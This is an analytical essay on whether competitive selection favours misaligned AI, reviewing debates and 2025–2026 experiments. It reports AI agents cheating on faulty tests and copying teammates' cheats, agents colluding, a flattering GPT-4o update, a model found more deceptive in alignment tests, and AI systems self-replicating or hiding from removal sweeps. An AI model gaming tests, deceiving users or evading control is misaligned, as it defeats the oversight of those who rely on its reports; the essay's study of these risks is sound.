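Even if the papers offered little evidence, events outside them could have offered plenty. In the four months between ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and Hendrycks's paper, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft launched Bing's the next day. Later that month Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) it shared only with approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. On 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude.

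These events mattered most to people who had imagined one project pulling far ahead. Hendrycks contrasted his view with one in which the only AI that matters is inside the leading laboratory's server room, and by March 2023 the latter view described the industry poorly. Several companies had comparable products, and outsiders had copies of a capable model on their own computers. This was only moderate evidence against the single-takeover scenario, because one developer could be level with its rivals for years and then jump ahead.

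Someone who already expected several developers to compete learned much less. She would have predicted that a popular product would attract rivals, but she might not have predicted that Microsoft would respond within ten weeks or release a chatbot that threatened people. So she had some reason to expect faster and more careless competition than before. She also learned from the leak that a developer can almost immediately lose the ability to withdraw a model, which matters if people hope to remove dangerous systems later. But people copied the model because it was useful and free, and nothing suggested that it spread because of a trait that reduced human control.

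The events of early 2023 gave almost no evidence about whether racing favours deceptive or uncontrollable systems over obedient ones. They did support the claims that many AI systems would exist and that companies would race, but many people in the field already accepted those claims.

Two of the web references in Hendrycks's paper have access dates of 12 and 13 December 2022, so he was working on it within two weeks of ChatGPT's release and well before Bing, Bard or the LLaMA leak. Those later events can't have given him the idea, though they may have brought the paper more readers.

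### Cowen's request for a model

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen criticized Hendrycks's paper in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% and said he could not see how the paper justified that figure. Cowen asked why Hendrycks had not built a formal model before reaching such an extreme conclusion, since evolutionary biology and economics are full of them.

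Cowen wanted the selection argument to account for the way people will, at least early on, copy and recommend the AIs that please them. People already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some might want ruthless assistants, but he didn't look for ruthlessness when he hired people and doubted that others always did.

He also wanted it to include contracts. Economists use principal-agent models to study how to pay someone whose work you can't fully observe. If an AI is indifferent to risk, its owner can make its reward depend entirely on results and might get the best possible performance. If the AI dislikes risk, it will do too little work, though often a fair amount. If it does none, people will stop investing in such AIs, and selection will work against AIs of that kind.

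Cowen's complaint has a precise version. Hendrycks described in words the Price equation, a general formula for how traits change in a population. When copies closely resemble their originals, it reduces to

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies each system leaves, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all AI systems ask permission before acting (*z* = 0) and half don't (*z* = 1). If those that don't ask leave 1.2 copies for every copy of the others, the covariance is 0.05 and the average *w* is 1.1. Their share rises from 50% to about 54.5% in one generation. If customers prefer systems that ask and the numbers are the other way round, it falls to about 45.5%. The equation holds in both cases. To know which we will get, someone has to model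 or measure what customers and companies choose, and Hendrycks had done neither.

Arguing in words rather than equations also makes mistakes harder to spot. Hendrycks wrote that kin selection happens only when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness. Under the standard rule, relatedness must instead be greater than that ratio. His conclusion still holds because humans and AIs aren't related, but anyone using the formula to calculate something would have noticed the mistake.

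On Cowen's point about pleasing people, the paper argues that a system that only seems useful will also spread, and that training that rewards answers people like can produce flattery. In an appendix to the revised version, Hendrycks added that human choices about AI mostly reflect competitive pressure, so they offer less protection than one might think. These are reasonable replies, but how much they matter depends on quantities that a formal model would have made explicit, such as how quickly customers discover that a system has misled them.

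Contracts reward what the owner can measure, a weakness Cowen passed over. He objected to two of Hendrycks's anecdotes about bad incentives: a dog that pushed children into the Seine to earn steaks for rescuing them, and a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi that led people to breed them. He thought the cobra story was probably false. Hendrycks's Volkswagen example is harder to dismiss. The company fitted cars with software that cut emissions only during official tests. An AI whose reward depends on test results could have the same incentive.

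Researchers published formal models in 2026, three years after Cowen asked for one. The arguments had become more prominent in the meantime without them.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

When *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, sceptical readers mostly accepted that AI would replace much human work, but they doubted that everyone would lose power as a result.

One objection was that if shareholders still own AI-run companies, they should receive the profits and decide how to spend them. Power might become dangerously concentrated, but some humans would hold it. The critic asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people instead of building more machines. He wanted a concrete story, even a caricature, in which AIs end up with the power and no humans benefit.

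One of the authors agreed with much of this, but could imagine serious disempowerment even if none of the critic's assumptions failed completely. This author thought the assumption about AI rights was the most likely to fail first. An AI that can own property has no shareholders to answer to. Kulveit and colleagues had also cited the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning capital doesn't guarantee lasting influence. But the aristocrats lost influence to other people, and many stayed rich, so the example is better evidence that today's owners could be replaced than that humans as a whole could be.

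Others objected that gradual disempowerment would add little to the risk from AI. If developers could cheaply make each AI do what its user wants, the danger would disappear, because people could ask their AIs what was going to happen and, if it was bad, get help organising with others to stop it. If developers failed to make AIs reliable, the main danger would be the familiar one of a takeover by AIs with goals of their own.

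The best answer to this was that people want incompatible things. Someone may want a good future but also want to avoid bad news, leave her beliefs unexamined and stay out of trouble with her neighbours. An AI could faithfully serve her wishes of the moment while she loses influence year by year. If the sceptic replies that such an AI isn't really on her side, then making AIs loyal becomes much harder, because developers must decide which of her wishes count, and customers may prefer an AI that doesn't nag them.

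The author who had replied about ownership also conceded that the paper hadn't explained how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover. This author said gradual disempowerment was interesting partly because it makes takeover more likely, much as a race between companies does. A society that has handed its companies and armies to AI would be easier for a hostile AI to seize, so someone could become more worried about gradual disempowerment without becoming less worried about takeover.

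Neither side in these exchanges relied much on recent facts about AI. Christiano had already raised the objection about loyal AIs in response to an earlier essay that made a similar claim, and nothing since had settled it.

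## What have tests and company conduct since 2025 shown?

Researchers began testing parts of the selection argument in 2025. Their experiments show that AI systems readily copy bad behaviour from one another, and that training a model to win over an audience can make it somewhat less honest. The experiments don't show that badly behaved systems become more widely used than well-behaved ones. Several companies have also delayed, withdrawn or weakened a system for safety reasons, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest versions of the argument.

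These events and experiments came too late to start the revival, though they may have sustained interest or persuaded people later. The earliest event dates from April 2025 and the earliest experiments from October 2025, at least two years after Hendrycks's paper.

### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closest to testing the economic version of the argument. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract engagement on social media. For each Amazon product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the message most of the audience chose. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the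 comments.

GPT-4o then looked for harmful content in messages about products, candidates and stories that the models hadn't seen in training. These are the percentages it flagged before and after training with text feedback:

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
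| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. But most of the rises are small. On the test set of 1,024 products, Qwen went from roughly 9 misleading sales pitches to 13, which could easily be chance. Nine rises out of ten are hard to attribute to chance, but only the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation looks too large for chance on its own.

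The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. Llama's disinformation also rose, by 26.2%, but winning and dishonesty didn't always rise together. With the simpler training method, Qwen misrepresented products over 50% more often than before, yet won only 50.08% of sales contests against its untrained version. On social media, Llama became more engaging while spreading less disinformation.

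El and Zou also asked people to compare product descriptions, and they preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The training had added about one misleading pitch in 300, far too few to explain that preference. Most of the advantage must have come from something else, probably a livelier style. If so, a company could remove the extra dishonesty and keep nearly all the extra sales.

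That is somewhat reassuring, though the models were small and lightly trained, and a stronger model might find lies that win over an audience. The experiment supports the selection argument's link from success to harm, because what pleases an audience can come with traits nobody asked for. It doesn't test whether dishonest systems spread further, because both messages in each training contest came from the same model and no developer gained or lost customers.

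### How bad behaviour passes between agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also change their behavior without retraining, because they read records of what they and others did before. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Alignment Tipping Process* by adding past choices and their rewards to each agent's instructions.

In one experiment, agents solved maths problems with or without a tool for running code. They lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or by more than about 42 on an easy one.

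Agents that had practised on easy problems mostly stopped using the tool on hard ones too. One version of the model Qwen3-4B, which the researchers had trained to use the tool, used it on 57.3% of hard problems at first and 17.2% after five rounds, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Under the experiment's point system, its average earnings on a hard problem fell from about 2.5 points to 2.0. This is a failure of learning, but an odd example of selection for bad behaviour, because agents that kept using the tool on hard problems would have earned more.

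A second experiment is closer to the argument. Eight agents each chose whether to collude. Colluders gained 20% of their capital if enough agents joined and lost 20% if too few did, while the other agents' capital stayed the same. Colluding was therefore profitable on average whenever it was more likely to succeed than fail. After each of three rounds, all the agents saw what the others had done and earned.

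In tests by Han and colleagues, the same agents could collude or not, depending on what their environment rewarded. When collusion needed only two or four agents to succeed, it spread, even among agents trained to avoid it. With a threshold of four, the better of two training methods cut collusion from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate then rose again. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed and it often died out almost completely.

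The paper concludes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as people intend, gives only limited protection. Its third experiment had a more encouraging result. Eight agents bargained over a number, some told to push it up and others to push it down. Agents without extra training increasingly gave up their assigned side over six rounds, but agents trained to stick to their roles rarely did.

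*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides much stronger evidence of copying. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

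The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests for each program was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Their instructions were not to write code that singled out particular tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it wrote code that passed the faulty test, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier programs, each labeled with whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, Vaid deliberately added accepted cheats to the file. A single one raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

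Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system had accepted anything. When the file contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they got no warning, 12 if they got one and 2 if they got two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning.

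These results are good evidence for the copying link, because Vaid varied what the agents saw and kept the models fixed. They also show how much depends on the people running the system. In the first round of the team experiment, a third of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work, because their instructions said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

The evidence for lasting inheritance is weaker. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. When the honest agents said nothing, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.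 On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Perhaps that problem was less tempting, but habits can't build up over generations, as selection arguments require, if they disappear with each new task.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. So models differ in whether they cheat, and selection requires such differences, but which model is selected depends on the buyer. A company that counted passed tests would prefer gpt-5.6-luna, while one that read the code would prefer Claude. Nobody in Vaid's experiments had to choose between the two, and no model gained users by cheating.

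The ranking may not hold elsewhere either. As Vaid notes, another 2026 study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

### Selection inside training

Other researchers have applied the mathematics of evolution to the training of a single model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, a scoring system rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the Price equation, the formula that Hendrycks had described in words, also applies to this process. The population consists of possible answers, and an answer "reproduces" by becoming more likely. For a trait that can be read off the answer itself, such as flattery,

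change in the average trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

where *s* is the amount of the trait in an answer and *ω* is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose 10% of answers contain flattery and training makes those answers 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is 0.02, and flattery rises to 12%.

If flattering answers also tend to be correct, rewarding correctness will make flattery more common, even though the reward doesn't target it. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". The extra dishonesty in *Moloch's Bargain* may be an example, as it may have increased because it accompanied a more persuasive style.

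To test the equation, researchers trained a very small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding it only for correct answers. Each question included the user's suggested answer, which was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. The equation closely matched the change in the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions, but it had to, apart from sampling error, because it follows from the definitions of its terms. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can measure selection inside training quite accurately, but it gives little evidence of how often selection favors harmful traits.

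Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, has a similar purpose. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, wrote it with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework measures which training pressures make a trait more common, so that people can compare rival explanations with numbers. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as working out what earns reward and doing that, whatever the intended task. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached the same conclusion in a toy model, where enough variety in training let reward-seeking take over even when it started out very rare.

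Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo and OpenAI reported on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and later versions were more likely to follow the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. That student project tested only one model, so it doesn't overturn the original result, but this sort of training may not always produce reward-seeking.

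This research is relevant to selection arguments because training supplies some of the variation on which population-level selection could act. But the research leaves out the step in which the worse model spreads further. Although the equation is the same for both, training changes a single model before customers and companies have chosen anything, and a model that picks up a bad trait in training may never reach a customer.

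*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models a level in between, where training recipes compete. Developers reuse recipes that do well in evaluation, so the features of those recipes become more common. According to the paper, this can go wrong if a recipe improves the score while making the model worse at its actual job. This is closer to the selection argument, but the result is theoretical. Testing it would require records of which recipes companies kept and why.

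### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a clear case of users favouring an unwanted trait. The update, released on 25 April, made the model so eager to please that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. In small trials before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it.

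People's approval favoured flattery, and OpenAI released the resulting model to a huge number of users. This is the kind of failure we would expect from the selection argument. But OpenAI reversed the change within days, which we wouldn't expect if competition left companies little choice. Users gave individual flattering answers good ratings but objected when they saw the overall pattern. Milder flattery might have earned the same ratings without anyone noticing.

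Users' attachment to a model's personality can also keep it in service after its developer meant to retire it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. GPT-4o no longer had the faulty update by then, but the same kind of attachment could keep a future model in service.

### Companies that held back

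If competition were strong enough to override safety, companies should rarely give up speed or capability to be safer, and those that did should fall behind. Three leading developers held back in autumn 2026.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. According to selection arguments, competition should favour these traits, but OpenAI selected against them before any customer could choose the model. It gave up fairly little by doing so, however, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

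The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models, which anyone can download, on an index of overall ability, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). But Moonshot was trying to prevent misuse by people, which is a different problem from AI escaping human control. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing skill back in.

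Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

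In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the delay's length. This forecast could be well off, but there is no reason to expect one company's pause to slow the whole field by the full length of the pause, especially when that company continues its smaller-scale research.

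The estimate supports one part of the selection argument, that a single careful company can do little if the others carry on. It doesn't measure what Anthropic lost by delaying. A six-week delay could lose the company important customers and barely change when dangerous AI arrives. If so, Anthropic's decision would be strong evidence that a leading company can resist competitive pressure, but only weak evidence that doing so helps.

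News reports also give a skewed sample of company behaviour. Companies have good reason to announce that they have shelved a model or delayed training, and to keep quiet about releasing one despite their staff's doubts. Hendrycks and colleagues' sample was skewed the other way, because they chose industrial disasters to illustrate the effects of competition. The three cases show that competition doesn't make restraint impossible, but they don't show how common restraint is, or whether companies would keep it up if it delayed them by a year instead of a few weeks.

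### Has competition made AI better aligned?

Some critics of selection arguments think competition is already pushing AI in a good direction. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* cites a post by Will Rinehart, who argued that models have scored better on alignment tests over time and that the pressure to release new ones has created "powerful incentives to build better alignment tools". Boudry adds that when a model appears to deceive people, its developer retrains it, so deception has so far made a model less likely to survive.

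Competition could plausibly explain the better test scores. Businesses don't want an assistant that ignores instructions or insults their customers, and complaints from GPT-4o users made OpenAI remove a fault within days. But the scores could also have improved because of regulation, fear of lawsuits, employees' values, or better methods. Crediting competition would require evidence that alignment improved faster where customers had more choice, or that better-aligned models won customers from their rivals.

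The scores may also make the models look safer than they are. In Vaid's experiments, a model that cheated 7% of the time when working alone cheated almost every time after seeing a teammate get away with it. Testing single agents would have missed most of this cheating. The GPT-4o update likewise passed OpenAI's tests because none of them measured flattery. And if GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than the models before it, as the Wall Street Journal's report suggests, progress in alignment is not steady even within one company.

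Competition probably improves the parts of alignment that customers can see. Anyone can tell when an assistant refuses a reasonable request, and users soon noticed that GPT-4o was fawning over them. Confident falsehoods are much harder to notice. In one of El and Zou's examples, the trained model said a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The simulated shoppers saw only the sales pitches, so they had no way to penalize the made-up detail.

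Buyers of AI agents are often in a similar position. A manager who orders a program may see that it passed every test without learning that the agent rigged one. In a related objection, Müller and colleagues argue that even if developers select for docile models, the platforms and users that adopt them may select for engagement or for the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that people would still be breeding AI for their own purposes, even if those purposes were bad.

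In a better test of the optimistic view, outsiders would compare competing models on traits that buyers can't easily see, such as whether an agent reports a faulty test or quietly works around it. Sales over the following year would show whether buyers rewarded honesty. If the honest models sold better only among customers who checked the code, competition would be rewarding alignment only as far as customers could verify it.

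## Is AI development natural selection or breeding?

AI development is a kind of breeding as long as buyers and developers decide which AI systems spread, much as breeders decide which animals have offspring and by what standard. What buyers can verify matters only while they make that decision. If AI systems copied themselves without anyone deciding they should, their evolution would be feral, like that of farm animals that escape and choose their own mates.

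The importance of an observation can depend heavily on which of these descriptions applies. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update is evidence that AI's breeders notice and remove some bad traits, but it is weak evidence about systems that no company could withdraw. A model that copies itself onto another computer is worrying if the danger is feral evolution, but almost irrelevant if the danger is that customers will prefer ruthless assistants.

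The main dispute over whether AI development is more like natural selection or breeding dates from 2025 and 2026, too late to have started the revival of selection arguments. It is still relevant to whether the revival was justified.

### Degrees of natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accepted that AI development may meet Lewontin's three conditions. But they pointed out that dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals. The conditions don't specify where variation comes from or who decides which variants survive. In their view, Hendrycks used this broad definition to show that natural selection applies to AI, then drew a conclusion about selfishness that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between blind selection and breeding because it has little theoretical importance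 in biology. Boudry and Friederich agreed about the biology, but thought the difference was decisive for predicting what AI will be like.

They borrowed a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves but don't mutate, so they are a marginal case. Bacteria that multiply, mutate and compete are much closer to the standard one. AI development differs from the standard case in several ways:

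| Feature | Standard natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation | Largely engineers' deliberate changes, with some trial and error |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a redesign from scratch |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From any earlier or rival system that developers can imitate |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

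Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Even if every change were random, a breeder who kept only the gentle puppies would get gentler dogs. By their standard, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to build, release and retire. But domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

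Market competition might still push the breeders towards an outcome none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich answered this objection with the example of nuclear power. Some early critics expected competition between suppliers to erode reactor safety, but it became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy. They admitted the comparison is imperfect, because regulators can check a reactor for well-understood faults, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI can fail in far more ways.

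They also considered an AI that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. They replied that this story is close to circular, because the AI must already be selfish to want to hide it. That reply is weak, because training could happen to produce a few models that hide their aims, and selection would then only have to spread them. Their better reply is that a Darwinian explanation needs many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers successfully selecting against selfishness. They knew of no compelling reason to expect this.

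Some features that make AI development less Darwinian could also make it more dangerous, by letting it move too fast for people to control. Boudry and Friederich noted that when developers borrow freely from one another, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection weakens. But borrowing also speeds up development. Bacteria can acquire resistance to antibiotics by taking genes from unrelated bacteria. An AI might similarly work out what it needs to survive and find code for it, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a summary of an argument by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry.

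Whether selection is blind and whether humans control it are separate questions, and AI risk depends mostly on the second. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, modelled AI systems that design their successors, with deliberate design replacing random mutation. Boudry and Friederich argued that such systems would plan their own evolution, so selection would not be blind. That gives us less reason to expect animal-like drives, but humans would no longer be the breeders.

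Boudry and Friederich conceded that truly feral AI would be a grave danger. They expected that if AI systems competed for survival and resources over many generations without human supervision, some would seek dominance and resist being switched off. They thought someone could start such a contest maliciously or by accident.

### Does selecting for intelligence weaken control?

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller and colleagues drew nearly the same distinction. In their "breeder" scenarios, people choose what to select for and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. One of their examples is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there without anyone designing them, though the programs never left their enclosed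 computing environment.

They found animal breeding much less reassuring. Farmers selected cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is largely what lets people control animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, whereas selecting for intelligence would make AI better at deceiving people and more likely to escape.

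Boudry replied that chess programs have been getting stronger for decades, and now far surpass the best human players, without becoming harder to control. But chess is a poor test, because a better chess program still only produces chess moves, while an AI agent that gets better at programming also gets better at breaking into computers. His more general point, that the ability to escape is different from an inclination to do so, holds up better. Müller and colleagues gave a good reason to expect the ability to grow, but a weaker one to expect the inclination to grow with it.

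Müller and colleagues also thought that Boudry and Friederich had imagined breeding under central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and rival companies all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues thought this looked more like ecology than farming. Boudry answered that thousands of farmers bred crops and dogs without central control, and that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that every lineage will end up selfish.

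This is a fair answer where buyers want different things, but if nearly all of them want a cheap assistant that doesn't keep asking permission, thousands of breeders will select for the same traits. Variety is also less reassuring when a single case can do the damage. Even if most people who modify open models are careful, one of them could release a version that copies itself.

### Containment and resistance

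Both sides expect feral AI to be hard to remove, because attempts to remove it would favour the systems best at avoiding removal. Müller and colleagues compared this to antibiotic resistance, which becomes common with heavy antibiotic use because the bacteria that survive treatment leave resistant descendants.

The effect can be very fast. Suppose that in a large feral population, one system in 1,000 is good at hiding. Each sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary systems and 50% of the hiders, and the survivors then multiply at the same rate. The ratio of hiders to ordinary systems rises fiftyfold with each sweep, so hiders make up about 5% of the population after one sweep and 71% after two.

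Müller and colleagues wrote that any control less than 100% efficient would select for the ability to get around it. They are right about the direction of selection, but imperfect control can still succeed. If the AI systems that hide triple in number between sweeps and each sweep catches 70% of them, their numbers still fall by 10% each time. Similarly, vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone.

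Boudry accepted the comparison with antibiotics and even thought that some AI systems would probably go feral eventually. He expected an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a true catastrophe. He added that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that humanity would have well-behaved AI to hunt down the feral kind.

The comparison with parasites assumes that AI will keep depending on people, which may not last. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but an AI population that could run its own power stations and chip factories would not need people. Boudry recognised a related exception, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction, and replied that feral AI would face domesticated AI instead of "large and dumb animals". That reply works only if the domesticated systems continue to side with people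 and remain a match for the feral ones.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Both sides have examined the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. The system evolves coding agents, which are programs that direct a language model to write and repair software. The agents' code changes while the underlying language model stays the same.

The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks one as a parent, favouring those with better scores, and a language model rewrites the parent's code to produce a new agent. The system scores the new agent on SWE-bench, a set of bugs in real software, or on Polyglot, a set of programming challenges. New agents that work join the archive and can become parents. Zhang and colleagues reported that the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot.

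Müller and colleagues considered this a step towards an ecosystem. An agent that is better at coding is also better at rewriting agents, so the process improves how it produces variation. Boudry considered it ordinary breeding, because people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. He compared the system to a corn breeder and Tierra to bacteria in a dish of antibiotics, in a line he credited to Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

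Boudry has the stronger argument, because the designers can change the benchmarks or stop the program. But unlike a farmer who looks at each calf before breeding it, they don't have to inspect each agent before it reproduces. They set a rule and let it run, so any trait that raises the score can spread unless the rule penalises it.

Pilgrim and colleagues showed that such a rule can go badly wrong. They had populations of 20 agents answer arithmetic questions. The agents were all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents.

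In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. They cut their output from 309 tokens to 160, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Some ended up with instructions such as "Do not write a single word", which stopped them from working through the sums.

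The agents never learned the rules of their market, so none of them could have been cheating deliberately. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random, accuracy drifted up to 67% instead of falling, so the rewriting alone can't explain the collapse. The collapse is another case of trait hitchhiking, because agents that wrote less also tended to be wrong. Still, this is breeding by an inattentive breeder. Anyone who checked a few answers would have noticed the problem, and wrong sums are far less serious than a loss of human control.

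### The letters in PNAS

Boudry condensed his case into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026 with a short reply from Müller and colleagues. They argued that breeding can fail even while people control it, because people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour and could miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have worked like this for millennia, choosing dogs by their looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genes.

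Dog breeders could tolerate missing rare failures, though, because one bad dog does limited harm. An AI system that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at a million daily uses. If even one of those could be catastrophic, the long history of dog breeding offers little reassurance about AI.

The two sides also disagreed about deception. Müller and colleagues thought that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire more abilities, including the ability to copy itself with heritable variation. Boudry thought that language models only appear to deceive. He argued that they continue stories in plausible ways and have nothing to gain from deception, because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

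That claim is too strong. User ratings helped produce the flattering version of GPT-4o, and user protests later kept GPT-4o in service after OpenAI replaced it. A model's effect on its users can therefore influence how long and how widely a company runs it. Flattery is milder than the deception Müller and colleagues fear, but selection can favour a misleading system whether or not it has intentions.

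Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and made unauthorised copies there. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced this behaviour, but said it could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry's response didn't discuss the experiments, though he supported a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The experiments are important evidence about feral evolution because they weaken the objection that AI can't reproduce unaided. But a feral lineage would also have to obtain computing power, survive attempts to remove it and pass on useful changes over many generations.

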